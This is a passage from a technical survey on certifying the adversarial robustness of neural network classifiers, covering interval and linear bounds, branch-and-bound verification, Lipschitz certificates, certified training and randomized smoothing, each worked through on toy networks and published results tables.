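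Chen and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with another one-pixel problem, in which the range from 0 to 1 is divided into equal stripes that alternate between two classes. With ten stripes and evenly spread pixel values, two codewords at 0.25 and 0.75 each cover five stripes, three of one class and two of the other, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Ten codewords, one in the middle of each stripe, allow perfect accuracy, but an attacker with a budget slightly above 0.1 can always push the pixel into a neighbouring stripe.

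The example proves less than it seems to. The true class changes from stripe to stripe, so no classifier could satisfy R there at that budget, with or without rounding. On photographs, the true label normally stays the same under small changes while the base model's output alternates, so a better base model could in principle remove the problem.

After adversarial retraining on rounded photographs, the network reached nearly 100% attack accuracy on its training images but stayed below 50% on test images. Chen and colleagues suggest that this training corrects the network's labels for the rounded images reachable from each training photograph, but that a test photograph has a different, equally enormous set of reachable images.

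They expect the same argument to cover other preprocessing defences, including thermometer encoding, which also amounts to rounding. Their negative result concerns fixed rounding, whereas Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, add random noise before discretizing. This lets them prove a lower bound on accuracy under ℓ∞ attack without listing the reachable images.

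## Certificates computed from the network's weights

Chen and colleagues could check every image that reached their base model because rounding left a finite number of them. Without rounding, the ball contains infinitely many images, so a proof has to cover them all at once. The network's weights make such a proof possible because they determine how much each score can change when the input changes.

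The methods in this section compute a number B(x, y) that is no larger than the smallest lead class y has over any other class anywhere in the ball. They then use this predicate:

P(x, y) ≡ { B(x, y) > 0 }

A positive B implies R(x, y), so a method is sound as long as B is a lower bound on the true minimum. The methods differ in how close B comes to that minimum and in how long B takes to compute.

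### A network with two ReLU units

A small network is enough to compare them. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

margin = 1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

Class A always scores 1, and class B scores ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The margin is A's score minus B's. At the input (0, 0) the margin is 1, so the classifier outputs A. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can set each coordinate of the input anywhere from −ε to ε.

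At (ε, 0) both units output ε, and the margin falls to 1 − 2ε. At (ε, ε) the first unit outputs 2ε and the second outputs 0, which gives the same margin. No point of the ball gives a smaller margin, as the case analysis below proves. The robust radius is therefore 1/2.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method tracks the range of every number in the network:

1. x₁ and x₂ each lie between −ε and ε.
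2. z₁ and z₂, the sum and difference of two such numbers, each lie between −2ε and 2ε.
3. ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) each lie between 0 and 2ε.
4. The margin is at least 1 − 2ε − 2ε = 1 − 4ε.

Each range contains every value that can occur, so B = 1 − 4ε is a valid lower bound. It is positive when ε is below 1/4, which is half the true radius.

The bound is loose because step 4 treats both units as reaching 2ε at the same input, although the first reaches it only when x₂ = ε and the second only when x₂ = −ε. Interval arithmetic keeps the range of each unit but ignores that both depend on the same x₂.

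Interval bound propagation (IBP) repeats these steps through all the layers of a real network. To find the upper end of a weighted sum, it uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. To find the lower end, it swaps the two. This takes little more computation than classifying the image. But every layer can discard more of the dependence between units, so on a deep network with ordinary training the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything.

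### Linear bounds

A linear bound keeps some of that dependence by describing each unit's output with a formula instead of a range. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The right side is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), and the graph of ReLU never rises above it. From below, ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z. These three lines enclose a triangle, so researchers call the description the triangle relaxation. (A relaxation replaces an exact condition with a looser one that is easier to work with.)

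In the toy network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so each unit satisfies ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + ε. Putting this into the margin gives

margin ≥ 1 − (z₁/2 + ε) − (z₂/2 + ε) = 1 − 2ε − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 1 − 2ε − x₁ ≥ 1 − 3ε

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The resulting bound, B = 1 − 3ε, is positive when ε is below 1/3. The remaining looseness comes from the sloping line, which allows each unit an output of 1.5ε at (ε, 0), where the actual output is ε.

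One way to use the triangle in a deep network is to give all the triangles to a linear programming solver, which finds the smallest margin that satisfies every inequality. The solver also needs the range from l to u for every unit, and computing the tightest ranges requires two more linear programs per unit. Another family of methods, which includes CROWN and DeepPoly, keeps only one upper line and one lower line per unit. These methods work backwards from the margin, replacing each unit with its upper line if the unit lowers the margin and with its lower line if the unit raises it. After the last replacement, the bound is a linear function of the pixels, and a simple formula gives its minimum over the ball.

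Any lower line αz with α between 0 and 1 is sound because it never exceeds ReLU. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how several methods differ mainly in their choice of this line. Fast-Lin gives it the same slope as the upper line. CROWN gets better results by adapting the slope to each unit's range, and a later version, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the best final bound. In the toy network both units lower the margin, so only the upper lines affect the bound, and CROWN gives the same 1 − 3ε as the linear program.

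### Splitting into on and off cases

A unit is unstable if its input can have either sign, and only unstable units need the triangle relaxation. If the sign is known, the unit is on or off throughout the ball. The toy network has two unstable units, so there are four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Margin in this case | Smallest value in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 − z₁ − z₂ = 1 − 2x₁ | 1 − 2ε |
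| on | off | 1 − z₁ = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 − 2ε |
| off | on | 1 − z₂ = 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 1 − 2ε |
| off | off | 1 | 1 |

Every point of the ball falls into at least one case, so B = 1 − 2ε is sound. The attacker can reach this value, so the method is complete here and certifies every budget below 1/2.

Mixed-integer programming leaves the case-splitting to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake developed a verifier of this kind in 2017. It gives each unstable unit a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and describes the unit's output h with four inequalities:

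h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. When a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe exactly the triangle. The triangle relaxation is therefore the exact problem without the requirement that the switches be whole numbers.

Trying every setting of the switches takes up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable units. Branch-and-bound avoids most of them by computing a quick bound first and splitting only when that bound is too weak. At ε = 0.3 the linear bound on the toy network is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so no split is needed. At ε = 0.4 it is −0.2, and the program splits on the first unit:

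- **First unit off:** the margin is at least 1 − (z₂/2 + ε). Since z₂ is at most 2ε, this is at least 1 − 2ε = 0.2, which settles the case without splitting the second unit.
- **First unit on:** the linear bound is still 1 − 3ε = −0.2, so the program splits on the second unit. Both of the resulting cases have a minimum of 0.2.

The proof needs three final cases instead of four. The reduction can be very large on a big network, because one positive bound eliminates every combination of the units not yet split. But no reduction is guaranteed. Complete verification is NP-complete in the loose sense explained earlier, and the worst-case time still grows exponentially.

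The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first of 13 tools. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, improves the slopes by gradient ascent, and splits units into on and off cases when the bound fails. The β part uses the constraint that defines each case. If a unit is off, its input z is at most 0, so adding βz for any positive β cannot raise the margin. A lower bound on the sum is therefore also a lower bound on the margin, and the program searches for the β that gives the highest bound. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of values, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

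A program can also split the ball itself. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes Charon, a verifier that first searches a region for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries to prove the region safe. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two and repeats both steps on each half. Smaller regions give tighter bounds, which help the proof, and make the search less likely to miss the worst point.

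On the toy network, applying interval arithmetic separately to n equal slices of the range of x₂ improves the bound from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 2ε − 2ε/n. Two slices are enough to make the bound positive at ε = 0.3, and five at ε = 0.4, but the number needed grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2. Splitting the two units instead needs at most four cases at any ε. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, but a photograph has thousands of values to split.

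Verifying each image in a test set separately takes a long time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, save time by verifying several balls in one proof. Their program analyzes each ball separately through the first layers and merges them at a later layer, where the network processes similar images in nearly the same way. Merging the balls at the input fails because even the two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in ℓ∞, and a region that contains both also contains many images unlike either. If a joint proof fails, the program removes the ball most likely to have caused the failure and continues with the others. The method made complete verification 2.3 times as fast on average on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and in the best case it cut the analysis from 24 hours to 6.

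### The convex relaxation barrier

Splitting is slow, so Salman and colleagues tested whether better linear bounds could make it unnecessary. They proved that the existing methods based on linear relaxations, though they looked quite different from one another, can do no better than the best bound available when each ReLU unit is relaxed to its own triangle. They then computed that bound on real networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

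The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST. The published error rates are converted to shares of test images. The fast bound comes from an algorithm by Wong and Kolter in the same family as CROWN. The mixed-integer solver had a time limit of one hour per image.

| Training | Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, mixed-integer | Certified, best triangle bound | Certified, fast bound |
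|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 97.95% | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 96.67% | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| for the fast bound | 0.1 | 95.91% | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

On the adversarially trained network, the best triangle bound certifies about ten percentage points more of the images than the fast one. But the exact method proves that at least 65.63% of the images are robust, so the relaxation falls at least 27 points short, however well it is solved. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It hardly matters for the network in the last row, which was trained to be certified by such a bound.

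The triangle relaxation is loose for several reasons. It treats each unit's range separately, so it ignores which combinations of inputs can occur within a layer. Errors in early ranges widen the later ones, and every unstable unit adds its own error.

Later methods overcome the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still bounds one unit at a time, but uses all the values that enter the unit's sum instead of the sum z alone. On the toy network, x₁ is at most ε, so the first unit's output is at most x₂ + ε and the second unit's is at most ε − x₂. Their total is at most 2ε, which gives the exact bound of 1 − 2ε without splitting. Multi-neuron relaxations describe several units jointly and can use the inequality ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2ε directly.

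In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove that even a relaxation that handles all the units of each layer jointly, as tightly as possible, is incomplete. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂) that fill a small triangle near the origin and two thin strips along the axes, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on all of these pairs.

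A convex relaxation can pass on only a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. A convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove any bound above 0, although the true minimum is 1. If the margin were this output minus 0.5, the network would be robust, but the relaxation could not certify it.

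Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large, even for relaxations that handle any fixed number of layers together. They also describe two ways to restore completeness. One adds specially designed ReLU units that carry the missing information forward without changing the network's output. The other divides the input region into pieces, and needs fewer pieces than a relaxation that treats each unit separately. These results concern what is possible in principle, while practical verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept a loose bound and tighten it by splitting.

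### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz certificate uses one number, the Lipschitz constant L, to bound how much the margin can change per unit of distance, rather than following the ball through the network. Within distance ε of x, the margin can fall by at most Lε, so B = margin(x) − Lε is a lower bound on the margin, and the certified radius is margin(x)/L.

Any L at least as large as the true constant is sound. Multiplying the constants of the layers is the way to get one that takes the least computation. In the ℓ∞ norm, z₁ and z₂ can each change by up to twice as much as the inputs, so the first layer's constant is 2. ReLU never increases a difference, so its constant is 1. The last step adds two outputs, so its constant is 2. The product is 4, and the certified radius is 1/4, the same as with intervals.

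The true constant follows from the formula for the margin in each on/off case. With both units on, the margin is 1 − 2x₁, which changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance. With only one unit on, both inputs have a coefficient of 1 or −1, so the limit is again 2. The true constant is therefore 2, and the certified radius is 1/2. The product is twice as large because the input change that moves z₁ most is not the one that moves z₂ most. Checking every case gives the exact constant of a tiny network, but a large network has too many cases to check, as in complete verification.

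The table compares the bounds at two budgets. The last column, which mostly follows Li and colleagues, shows how worst-case running time grows for a network with l layers of w units.

| Method | Bound on the margin | Certifies ε below | At ε = 0.3 | At ε = 0.4 | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | 1/4 | −0.2, unknown | −0.6, unknown | lw² |
| Lipschitz, product of layers | 1 − 4ε | 1/4 | −0.2, unknown | −0.6, unknown | lw² |
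| Linear bounds | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 | 0.1, robust | −0.2, unknown | lw³ |
| Splitting into cases | 1 − 2ε | 1/2 | 0.4, robust | 0.2, robust | 2ˡʷ |
| Lipschitz, true constant | 1 − 2ε | 1/2 | 0.4, robust | 0.2, robust | no fast general method known |

On an ordinary deep network the product of layer constants is usually far too large to be useful. Lipschitz-bounded networks solve this by design. Each layer has a constant of at most 1, so the product is at most 1 however many layers there are. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate for a network whose list of scores has constant L in the ℓp norm:

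c(x) = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The factor 2^(1/q) accounts for the possibility that the winning score falls while a rival score rises. It is √2 in the ℓ2 norm and 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. In the toy network, the score of A is constant, so the factor is unnecessary and the formula gives only 1/4, even with the true constant. Bounding the margin directly avoids this loss.

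This approach works well for the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. The toy network's first layer stretches every input by exactly √2 while turning and reflecting it, and the last step has a constant of √2. The product of the two constants is 2, which is also the network's true ℓ2 constant, so the certificate based on this product gives the exact ℓ2 radius of 1/2. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks often use layers that, like this one, stretch all directions equally.

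Once such a network is trained, computing a certificate takes a single run, followed by subtracting two scores and dividing by a constant. However, limiting the network's Lipschitz constant restricts which functions it can learn. The certificate can also be smaller than the true distance to the boundary, because the score may change more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score near the boundary equals the distance to it, which makes the certificate exact there. Standard attention layers, which many current networks use, have no finite Lipschitz constant and need a different design.

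### Training a network so that its certificate succeeds

Two equally robust networks can differ greatly in how easy they are to certify. A second toy network has a single unit and the margin 1 − 2ReLU(x₁), and its robust radius around (0, 0) is also 1/2. Interval bounds place ReLU(x₁) between 0 and ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 2ε, and the method that needs the least computation is exact for this network. Certified training searches for weights like these by including the certificate's bound in the quantity it minimises.

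Adversarial training does not do this. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with certifiably trained ones of the same design. A branch-and-bound verifier ran for up to 600 seconds per image. "Accuracy under attack" is accuracy under AutoAttack, and the certified share covers only the first 500 test images.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified |
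|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The 0.0% means only that the verifier proved none of the 500 images robust in the time allowed. Certified training closes most of the gap between the share of images that attacks fail to break and the share that a verifier can prove robust, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about 7 points at the smaller budget and 23 at the larger one. The drop is much smaller on MNIST. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a loss of 0.58 points at a budget of 0.3.

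Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the network does worse. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lead of the correct class. Ideally, training would use the smallest lead in the ball, but computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification. An attack finds a lead at or above this minimum and so gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a certificate gives a lead at or below the minimum and so an upper bound on that loss. In the first toy network at ε = 0.3, the strongest attack finds a lead of 0.4, for a loss of 0.51, and the interval bound on the lead is −0.2, for a loss of 0.80.

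Early certified training used only the certificate's loss. To reduce it, the network has to keep its intervals narrow everywhere, which restricts what it can learn. The best current methods for ReLU networks mix the two:

- **CC-IBP** averages the margins. With equal weights, the example gives a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.64.
- **MTL-IBP** averages the losses, which gives 0.66.
- **SABR** computes interval bounds over a smaller box inside the ball, placed around a point that an attack has found.

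None of these mixtures is a sound bound, but they don't have to be, because a sound verifier checks the finished network without relying on how it was trained. In results that Melis and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, pure interval training reached 67.49% accuracy with 55.99% certified, and MTL-IBP, one of the mixtures, reached 78.82% with 64.41%. MTL-IBP did better partly because branch-and-bound can certify a network even when its intervals are too wide to certify it on their own.

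Training on intervals usually works better than training on linear bounds, even though linear bounds are tighter and so restrict the network less. Melis and colleagues cite work by Jovanović and colleagues that attributes this to how the bounds respond to small changes in the weights. An interval bound changes continuously, but a CROWN-type bound may choose a lower line of slope 0 or slope 1 for each unit, depending on which fits the unit's range better, so a tiny change in one weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump. Training follows gradients, which don't reflect these jumps. Interval training also tightens the intervals on the finished network, so the looseness measured on an ordinary network overstates how loose they are after interval training.

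This is evidence about how well current training works and does not mean that loose bounds are inherently better. De Palma notes that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and that researchers are trying to make them easier to train.

Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy with distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is adversarially trained and has good accuracy but almost no certificates. In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the student learns to match the values in the teacher's last layer before the scores, while the CC-IBP loss keeps the student certifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over six training runs, CC-Dist raised accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and the certified share from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, accuracy rose by about one point and the certified share did not change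 measurably.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, is simpler. The student receives an attacked image and learns to give the same class probabilities that the teacher gives for the original. A separate interval loss makes the student certifiable. In their own comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy, 65.20% against 59.80% for CC-Dist, but CC-Dist had the higher standard accuracy, 81.04% against 79.21%.

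That gap probably overstates the difference, because CC-Dist ran with settings chosen for AD-CERT. The published CC-Dist network certifies 64.60% under its own settings, compared with 65.08% for the main AD-CERT network. The two methods mostly differ in how they trade off accuracy and certification.

The weight on the interval loss controls this compromise. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. Lowering it raised both accuracy and accuracy under attack. The certified share also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but then fell sharply when the verifier could no longer prove much about the network.

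Even with distillation, the AD-CERT student is almost 20 percentage points less accurate than its teacher at the larger perturbation budget of 8/255. At that budget, SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network designed for the ℓ∞ norm, certifies more CIFAR-10 images than any of the ReLU networks in the comparison, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation there. At 2/255, however, SortNet falls well behind both distillation methods in accuracy and in the share of images certified.

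## Certificates from random noise

Bounds computed from the weights get looser as networks get deeper, and each new type of layer needs its own bound. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it only needs to run the network. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and derives a certified radius from how often the network predicts each class. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and it depends on random samples.

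Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) proved the first certificate of this kind in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a property of randomised computations on a database: changing one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, and averages each class's score over many noisy runs. Privacy theory limits how far an attacker within the budget can move these averages, so the prediction is stable if

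top average > e²ᵃ × (highest other average) + (1 + eᵃ)δ

Here a and δ measure how much the output probabilities can change. With eᵃ = 1.2 and δ = 0.01, if a rival class averages 0.30, the top class must average more than 0.454. PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on a large network for ImageNet.

Its radii were smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that can be proved from the class probabilities alone when the noise is normally distributed.

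### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any classifier F, the base classifier, and add an independent random number to every input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier G outputs the class that F is most likely to give on such a noisy copy:

G(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[F(x + noise) = c]

Suppose F outputs A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that G outputs A at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

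c(x) = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The theorem covers an open ball, so a certificate for the closed ball of radius ε needs a strict inequality:

P(x, y) ≡ { G(x) = y and c(x) > ε }

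If every other class has probability at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). This is larger than the radius from p alone when several other classes share the remaining probability. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.38, compared with 0.13 from p alone.

The certificate applies only to G, so it gives no guarantee if F is deployed instead. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which σ = 1 and F outputs B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, 54% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so G outputs A with a certified radius of 0.1. But F outputs B at every point within that radius.

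The example also shows that the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Away from 0, even less of the noise falls in the interval, so G outputs A everywhere and its robust radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues can make the certified radius as small as they like by widening the interval slightly.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the exact ℓ2 radius. Smoothing leaves the three-pixel classifier's output unchanged at every noise level. With σ = 0.05, the three-pixel classifier outputs A on 59.7% of noisy copies of the original image, and 0.05 × Φ⁻¹(0.597) is about 0.0122, the ℓ2 radius found earlier.

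Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that, under smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. Smoothing therefore gives a Lipschitz certificate whose constant comes from the noise instead of the weights.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof assumes only that F outputs A with probability at least p on noisy copies of x. If an attacker moves the input to x + δ, the worst case is the classifier that satisfies this assumption and has the lowest probability of outputting A on noisy copies of x + δ.

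That classifier has to assign A to a set of points that catches a share p of the noise around x. To do as badly as possible at x + δ, it should choose points that noise around x + δ rarely reaches. For any point z, the likelihood of landing there from x + δ, divided by the likelihood of landing there from x, is

exp(δ·z/σ² + a constant)

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore gives A to the points furthest back in that direction, until they make up the share p. They form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here at right angles to δ. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.)

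Only movement along δ now matters. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, and after the move the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A's guaranteed share of the votes is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, moving the input by 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes, and moving it by 0.64 can reduce A's share to 50%.

When there are two classes, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because F could be the half-space classifier. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) obtained a larger radius for decision trees by also using the trees' structure.

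### The certification algorithm

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run F on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class, A, as a guess.
2. Run F on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound p from the count. This is the probability at which A would get at least that many votes with a chance of exactly α = 0.001.
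4. If p is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh samples because the class that wins the first sample tends to get a share of the votes above its true probability. Even if two classes are equally likely, one of them still wins any given sample, and reusing those votes would overestimate its probability. A wrong guess in the first step normally leads only to an abstention, because only the most likely class can have a true probability above 1/2.

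With σ = 0.5, the algorithm gives these results:

| Votes for A out of 100,000 | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.906 |
| 99,000 | 0.98899 | 1.145 |
| 90,000 | 0.89704 | 0.632 |
| 60,000 | 0.59520 | 0.120 |
| 50,300 | 0.498 | abstains |

The first row shows the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples. When the votes are unanimous, the lower bound p satisfies pⁿ = α, so p = 0.001^(1/100,000). Even if F gives every input the same label, so that G's robust radius is infinite, the algorithm returns 1.906. Ten times as many samples would raise this cap only to about 2.17. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives a radius of only 3.81σ for that many samples and requires about 218,000 for 4σ.

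### The choice of noise level

A larger σ raises the cap and increases every radius, but the added noise also hides more of the image. The table gives the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, along with the caps calculated from the formula.

| σ | Cap | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
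| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling cap and do not show that the classifier fails at those radii. With σ = 0.25, a quarter of the images have a certificate at radius 0.75, but the cap prevents any certificate at 1.0, regardless of the network.

On 500 ImageNet images, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The paper's summary table lists 19% at a radius of 2.0 under σ = 0.5, which is impossible because certified radii at that noise level are capped at 1.91. The detailed results list the 19% under σ = 1.

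Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with Wong and colleagues' certified training method on the same small network. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. It did better still with a 110-layer network, much larger than other certification methods of the time could handle.

### What the failure probability covers

For one fixed classifier, noise level and input, each run of the algorithm has a probability of at most α of returning a radius within which G's output changes. The only randomness is in the noise that the algorithm draws. If the lower bound p is correct, the theorem covers every point within the radius, including the one that an attacker with complete knowledge of the network would choose.

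A failure probability of 0.1% means that, for any given image, at most one run in 1,000 on average certifies a radius that is too large. For example, if G's output changes within 0.5 of an image, every run that certifies a radius above 0.5 there is wrong. The 0.1% is not the share of attacks that succeed, the share of the ball that is unsafe or the share of images on which the method fails. It also does not give a particular certificate a 99.9% chance of being true.

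The condition "the algorithm returns y and a radius above ε" is not strictly a local certificate, because on rare runs it is true while the robustness predicate is false. Jin and colleagues therefore classify smoothing as approximate.

The failures can add up over many runs. Across 10,000 images, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. An attacker who could resubmit a non-robust input 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, would have up to a 63% chance of getting a false certificate. Lowering α to 0.000001 would allow far fewer failures and reduce the cap in the example only from 1.91 to 1.82.

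Computing G(x) without a radius takes fewer samples. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per prediction, and the system abstained when the vote was too close. Accuracy was 65%, and the system abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can force more abstentions by moving an image just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly even. G's label is unchanged there, but 100 samples may not be enough to identify it.

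### Training on noise, or removing it first

Smoothing certifies useful radii only if F classifies noisy images correctly. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.91. Training on clean photographs alone does not expose a network to such noisy images, so Lecuyer et al. and Cohen et al. added noise during training.

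Denoised smoothing, an alternative from 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, and anyone can download one already trained. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as the practical way to avoid training a model from scratch, and proposes a third option, adapting a trained model to noise by fine-tuning a small number of parameters.

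Here F is the denoiser and the classifier together, and the theorem holds for any F. A poor denoiser makes the votes disagree, which shrinks the radius, but the radius remains valid. The preprocessing defences that BPDA defeated also transformed the image first, but their security depended on the transformation.

Zargarbashi and colleagues give recent figures for both approaches on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. A ResNet-50 trained on noise had a certified accuracy of 47.62% at radius 0.5 and 41.12% at 0.75. A pipeline like that of Carlini and colleagues, with a diffusion model followed by a large vision transformer, reached 51.60% and 48.19%. The improvement may not come entirely from the denoiser, because the transformer is a much bigger network than the ResNet-50 and the pipeline used 10,000 samples per image instead of 2,000.

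### Noise for discrete inputs

Gaussian noise makes little sense for text, molecules or other inputs with discrete values. Lee and colleagues certify robustness within an ℓ0 budget, which limits how many values the attacker may change but not the size of each change. They randomize the input by keeping each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replacing it with another permitted value, chosen at random.

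The search for the worst classifier works as before, except that the noisy inputs now fall into a finite number of groups with the same likelihood ratio. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, the noise keeps each bit with probability 0.8, and the attacker flips one bit. The other bits have the same noise distribution before and after the attack, so only the flipped bit matters:

| Value of that bit after the noise | Probability from the original | Probability from the attacked string |
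|---|---|---|
| original value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| flipped value | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose F outputs A with probability 0.9 on noisy copies of the original. The worst classifier first assigns A to the whole first group, which has probability 0.8 before the attack and 0.2 after it. The remaining 0.1 comes from the second group, where probabilities are four times as large after the attack, so it becomes 0.4. The total after the attack is 0.6, which is above 1/2, so no single flip can change the prediction.

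By the same calculation, A's probability must exceed 0.875 for a budget of one flip, 0.969 for two and 0.992 for three. A program can compute these thresholds once and reuse them for every input. Lee and colleagues tested the method on images and molecules, where it certified more than earlier methods that they adapted from continuous inputs.

### ℓ∞ radii and dimension

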